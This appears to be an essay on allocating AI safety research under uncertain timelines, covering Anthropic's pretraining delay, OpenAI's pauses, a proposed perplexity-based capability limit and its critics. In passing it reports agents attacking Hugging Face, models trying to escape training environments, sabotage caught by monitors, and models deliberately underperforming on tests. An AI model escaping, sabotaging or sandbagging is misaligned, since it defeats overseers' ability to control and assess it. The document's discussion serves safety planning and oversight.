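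Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the government specify in advance the capability thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to become dangerous. Incentives would lead a company that crossed a threshold to move resources from its riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, but they think preparation is worthwhile either way. A safety lead could write a smaller version of this plan for one company, naming the teams it would reassign.

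### Changing too often and changing too late

According to Freedom Bunker's partisan article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. A safety team that spent a week replanning after each release would have lost four weeks out of about five. A release should change the plan only if it changes the time available or what developers are willing to adopt.

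Switching projects takes time. If a team has 20 weeks left and would need six of them to learn a new project, that project has to be worth at least 20/14, or about 1.4, times as much per week as the old one to justify the switch. With ten weeks left, it has to be worth at least 2.5 times as much. A planner should therefore become more reluctant to switch as the deadline approaches, even though the pressure to switch is greatest then.

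News about timelines is harder to handle. In November, the evaluation group METR published a report on how quickly AI was speeding up AI research, and many people shortened their forecasts. *AI #194*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027. Thezvi took the risk seriously but thought people had updated too much, and advised them to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

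The earlier team of twenty had twelve people on an ambitious programme, based on a 50% chance of a long wait. If such news leads the planner to lower that chance to 35%, the programme's chance of having enough time falls from 30% to 21%, and the best number of people to assign to it falls to about eight. But keeping all twelve on it would remove 12.8% of the risk, compared with 13.1% for the new best division, and retraining four people might use up much of that difference. The planner could reasonably wait for a second piece of evidence before moving anyone, and assign any new recruits to quick techniques in the meantime.

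The opposite mistake is to wait for proof. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left in autumn 2026 and criticised the company for fixing problems only when they emerge. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his argument that this practically guarantees failures, and that AI companies should learn from the redundancy in nuclear engineering and aviation. Trial and error is a poor method for preventing accidents that nobody can undo, though it works for smaller failures, such as a coding agent breaking a test.

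A trigger therefore has to allow for the time its response takes. If better security takes nine months to build and a dangerous model could arrive in six, the company should already be building. If it waits until the model arrives, the security will be at least nine months late.

### What Anthropic can do in six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Scripps News adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called such delays costly.

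Mathur gives the fullest list of uses for the time. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is replacing outside software with its own. It is also improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks, and checking whether major algorithm changes would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

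The delay comes before training, so researchers can't use it to audit the new model. They can improve the data and the monitors, but they have to test these improvements on older models and hope the results carry over. A six-week delay after training would be better for finding the new model's own faults, but the earlier delay is better for protecting its weights, since the security has to be ready before the weights exist.

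The estimates below are rough judgements.

| Work | What six weeks could achieve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Repairs to known faults, and stricter limits on who can reach the weights | Replacing outside software, and finding faults nobody has looked for |
| Monitoring | A working monitor for known kinds of misbehaviour | Monitoring that still works when models reason internally |
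| Training data and tasks | Removing tasks that reward cheating | Learning whether the changes improved the finished model |
| Outside assessment | Agreeing on access and running the first tests | Several months of investigation |
| Full understanding, proofs or a theory of goals | A few small experiments | Years of research |

Even one careful outside check takes longer than Anthropic's six-week delay. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working within the company for four months, almost three times as long as the delay, to examine whether training rewarded subversion and whether anyone would detect it. In September, Amodei had hoped for much more time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief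 that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. Six weeks is 6% to 12% of that time.

The staff moves may matter more than the delay. A hundred people provide about 12 person-years of work in six weeks, but 100 person-years if they stay for a year. Amodei's announcement covers more than 100 people, including some senior technical leaders. People who used to train and run models can probably help with security and monitoring almost at once, though few will be ready to work on a theory of how goals form. A safety lead's main priority should be keeping these people after January, when the training teams will want them back. Before the new run starts, the lead should ask for them to stay for a minimum period, such as a year.

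Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Meanwhile, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. *Same Song, New Ticker* still argues that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

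That is a fair reason to believe the delay is real, but not to rely on it, because a funder can't tell whether the six weeks will be extended to twelve or whether the next model will be delayed at all. An outside project that needs Anthropic to wait until March should also have a version that is useful in January.

### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend that period.

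The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps to build its successor, and it lengthens the development cycle proportionally more as AI research speeds up. If each generation takes six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8%, and a 90-day wait by up to about half. If AI cut the cycle to two months, the same waits would add up to 23% and about 150%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would continue the research during the wait. According to KTVU, METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025.

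Two weeks is enough time to run a round of tests whose tools already exist, but not to find out why a model failed one and retrain it. Ninety days might be enough for that, and would be close to the length of Apollo's assessment.

For safety researchers, the exemption may be worth as much as the wait, because they can use the company's best model while the capability teams can't. To benefit, they need tasks, benchmarks and processors ready on the first day, since any time spent deciding what to ask comes out of the 14 days.

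Tech Trenches objects that the company itself draws the line between safety and capability work. This is a weakness, since training on human feedback counted as both. A company could reduce it by sorting its projects into the two groups before the model exists and showing the list to an outside evaluator. It should postpone projects that fall into both groups.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses followed problems it had already found. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that in August the company slowed the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns. Axios reported that OpenAI had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant for deployment after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

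In September, OpenAI went further and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, after safety tests. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International) reports that the company also stopped training its most advanced models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards.

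The pauses did lead to lasting changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI monitors every internal use that involves tools and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before it reaches customers. The company also now writes safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

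Anthropic presented its delay as a precaution. Acting before an accident is clearly better if the company knows what to fix, but an accident makes it easier to decide when to resume. If agents escape through a network connection, engineers can close that route and test whether a model gets out again. A company that pauses to improve alignment in general has no such test and can declare the goal met at any time. A planner should therefore set a measurable condition for ending a precautionary delay, such as having a monitor that catches 90% of sabotage attempts written by an outside team.

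A pause also frees processors. Before the next pause, a safety lead should agree with the company that some of the freed processors will go to safety experiments, and keep a few experiments ready that take two weeks or less.

### A limit that lifts when monitoring improves

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers across the industry agree on a limit to how capable their models may become, and not cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. His example of a sufficient milestone, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

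The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a passage it has never seen, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If it assigns the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p. The average loss is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

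OpenAI measured its models on code from its own internal systems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the results.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
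| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further new abilities, which OpenAI can't yet name |

The last row is an extrapolation, not the proposed limit, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not specify an initial limit or a date. He wants an agreement soon because AI could produce a rush of pretraining advances as early as 2027, and he expects today's methods of auditing alignment to get worse. Reuters reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal. No other developer appears to have accepted a limit.

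Such an agreement would change which safety research companies want. At present, work on a better monitor competes with product work for staff. Under the limit, no company could train a more capable model until somebody built that monitor, so even the product teams would want it finished. Demand would probably grow most for methods that read a model's internal activity, because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Demand for proofs and theories of goals would grow only if they helped to reach the milestone.

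Companies would also have a strong reason to pass the milestone with as little work as possible. If it required a monitor to catch 90% of a fixed set of sabotage attempts, they would soon build one that caught those attempts and perhaps little else. Several outside teams should write new attempts for every test and keep them secret. The concern about legible problems applies here too, so a funder could pay one team to define and attack the milestone and another to study problems it leaves out.

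An agreed limit should also move some people to slower work, but fewer if the agreement may not hold. Suppose a limit that holds would raise an ambitious programme's chance of having enough time from 15% to 30%. In the example with twenty people, the programme's staff should then grow from five to twelve if the limit is certain to hold. If the planner thinks the agreement has a 40% chance of holding, the overall chance of enough time is 21%, and the programme should get about eight people.

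### What the measure misses

Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test data, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that lowest score, a small improvement could mean a large gain in ability.

The most serious of these problems seems to be that the measure misses progress made after pretraining. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that time came from training models to reason and from other work after pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more useful now, but a company that reached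 the limit could still put its effort into the later stages of training.

Comparing companies' scores is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 1,000 on a passage. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 1.25, although they predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text removes this difference. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this when his company published a score of 0.819 for its model. That score was directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to its test data. Other developers would need a shared test, preferably one that an independent body keeps secret.

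O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects more broadly that predicting text well doesn't show what an agent will do once it has access to other systems. He would base the limits on whether models can complete dangerous tasks and whether they stay within their permissions. Those tests measure dangerous behavior more directly, but a model can deliberately do badly on them, and OpenAI expects models to get better at noticing tests. Faking poor prediction during pretraining without anyone noticing would probably be harder. That is a reason to use both perplexity and these tests, and Pachocki did propose "other measurements" alongside perplexity.

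### Whether slowing down serves the leaders

Some critics think calls for restraint are meant to protect the companies making them. In October 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to shape regulation in the company's favour. But Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. A year later, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that rules for laboratories that can afford large legal teams would let the leading laboratories write the rules and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

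Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes similar criticism from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a distraction and said that unsafe laboratories should shut down. Huang also has an interest in the outcome, because Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI laboratories use.

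A rule can reduce risk whatever the motives behind it, but its form affects who gains. A cap on capability binds the leaders first and lets others catch up, though it also stops anyone from overtaking them. Expensive licences and audits burden small companies most unless the rule exempts models far below the frontier. Fist and colleagues' criteria for policy include that it shouldn't systematically disadvantage cautious developers or create a regulator that a few companies could use to concentrate power. On the first criterion, thezvi supports compulsory risk reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but worries that a company could easily write one that satisfied the law and revealed little.

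For a research plan, the dispute is mainly a reason to doubt that a slowdown will come soon or last. A chief executive's speech should not be enough to set off the agreed-slowdown trigger. The trigger could require that at least two leading developers accept the same limit and that an outsider can check it. Nothing announced by the end of November 2026 would meet that standard.

### Two ambitious programmes that changed course

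Ambitious programmes also need triggers for revising their plans, and two well-known programmes have changed direction for reasons related to the pace of AI. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of the technical research it was known for. It had concluded that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. Its main aim became persuading governments to agree to stop the development of AI more capable than people.

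This fits the reasoning behind a portfolio, since a programme that can't finish before its deadline is worth little unless somebody moves the deadline. But MIRI's judgement depended on its unusual pessimism about how hard alignment was and how much time was left. A funder who saw a 50% chance of having much more time would have had less reason to stop. Krakovna had valued MIRI because no other group shared its combination of assumptions, so its change of direction also left a gap that other funders needed to consider.

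The UK's Safeguarded AI programme set out to combine AI with mathematical guarantees. Its funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, planned to support both mathematical tools and a dedicated group to develop AI that would use them. In late 2025, the agency dropped its plan for the group and broadened the work on the tools, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that a specialised effort no longer seemed the best use of the money.

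Fast progress led MIRI to give up on finishing its research in time, while the British agency expected the same progress to supply part of what it needed. The agency's revision resembles the earlier advice to leave the search for proofs to AI researchers. It would look mistaken if the general models proved untrustworthy or if their developers withheld the best ones.

A funder who closes a programme should keep the parts that would be slow to rebuild. Paying two or three people for a year to write up the failed approaches and maintain the software costs little compared with assembling a new team. If a slowdown then gives the field five more years, someone will still know where to resume the work.
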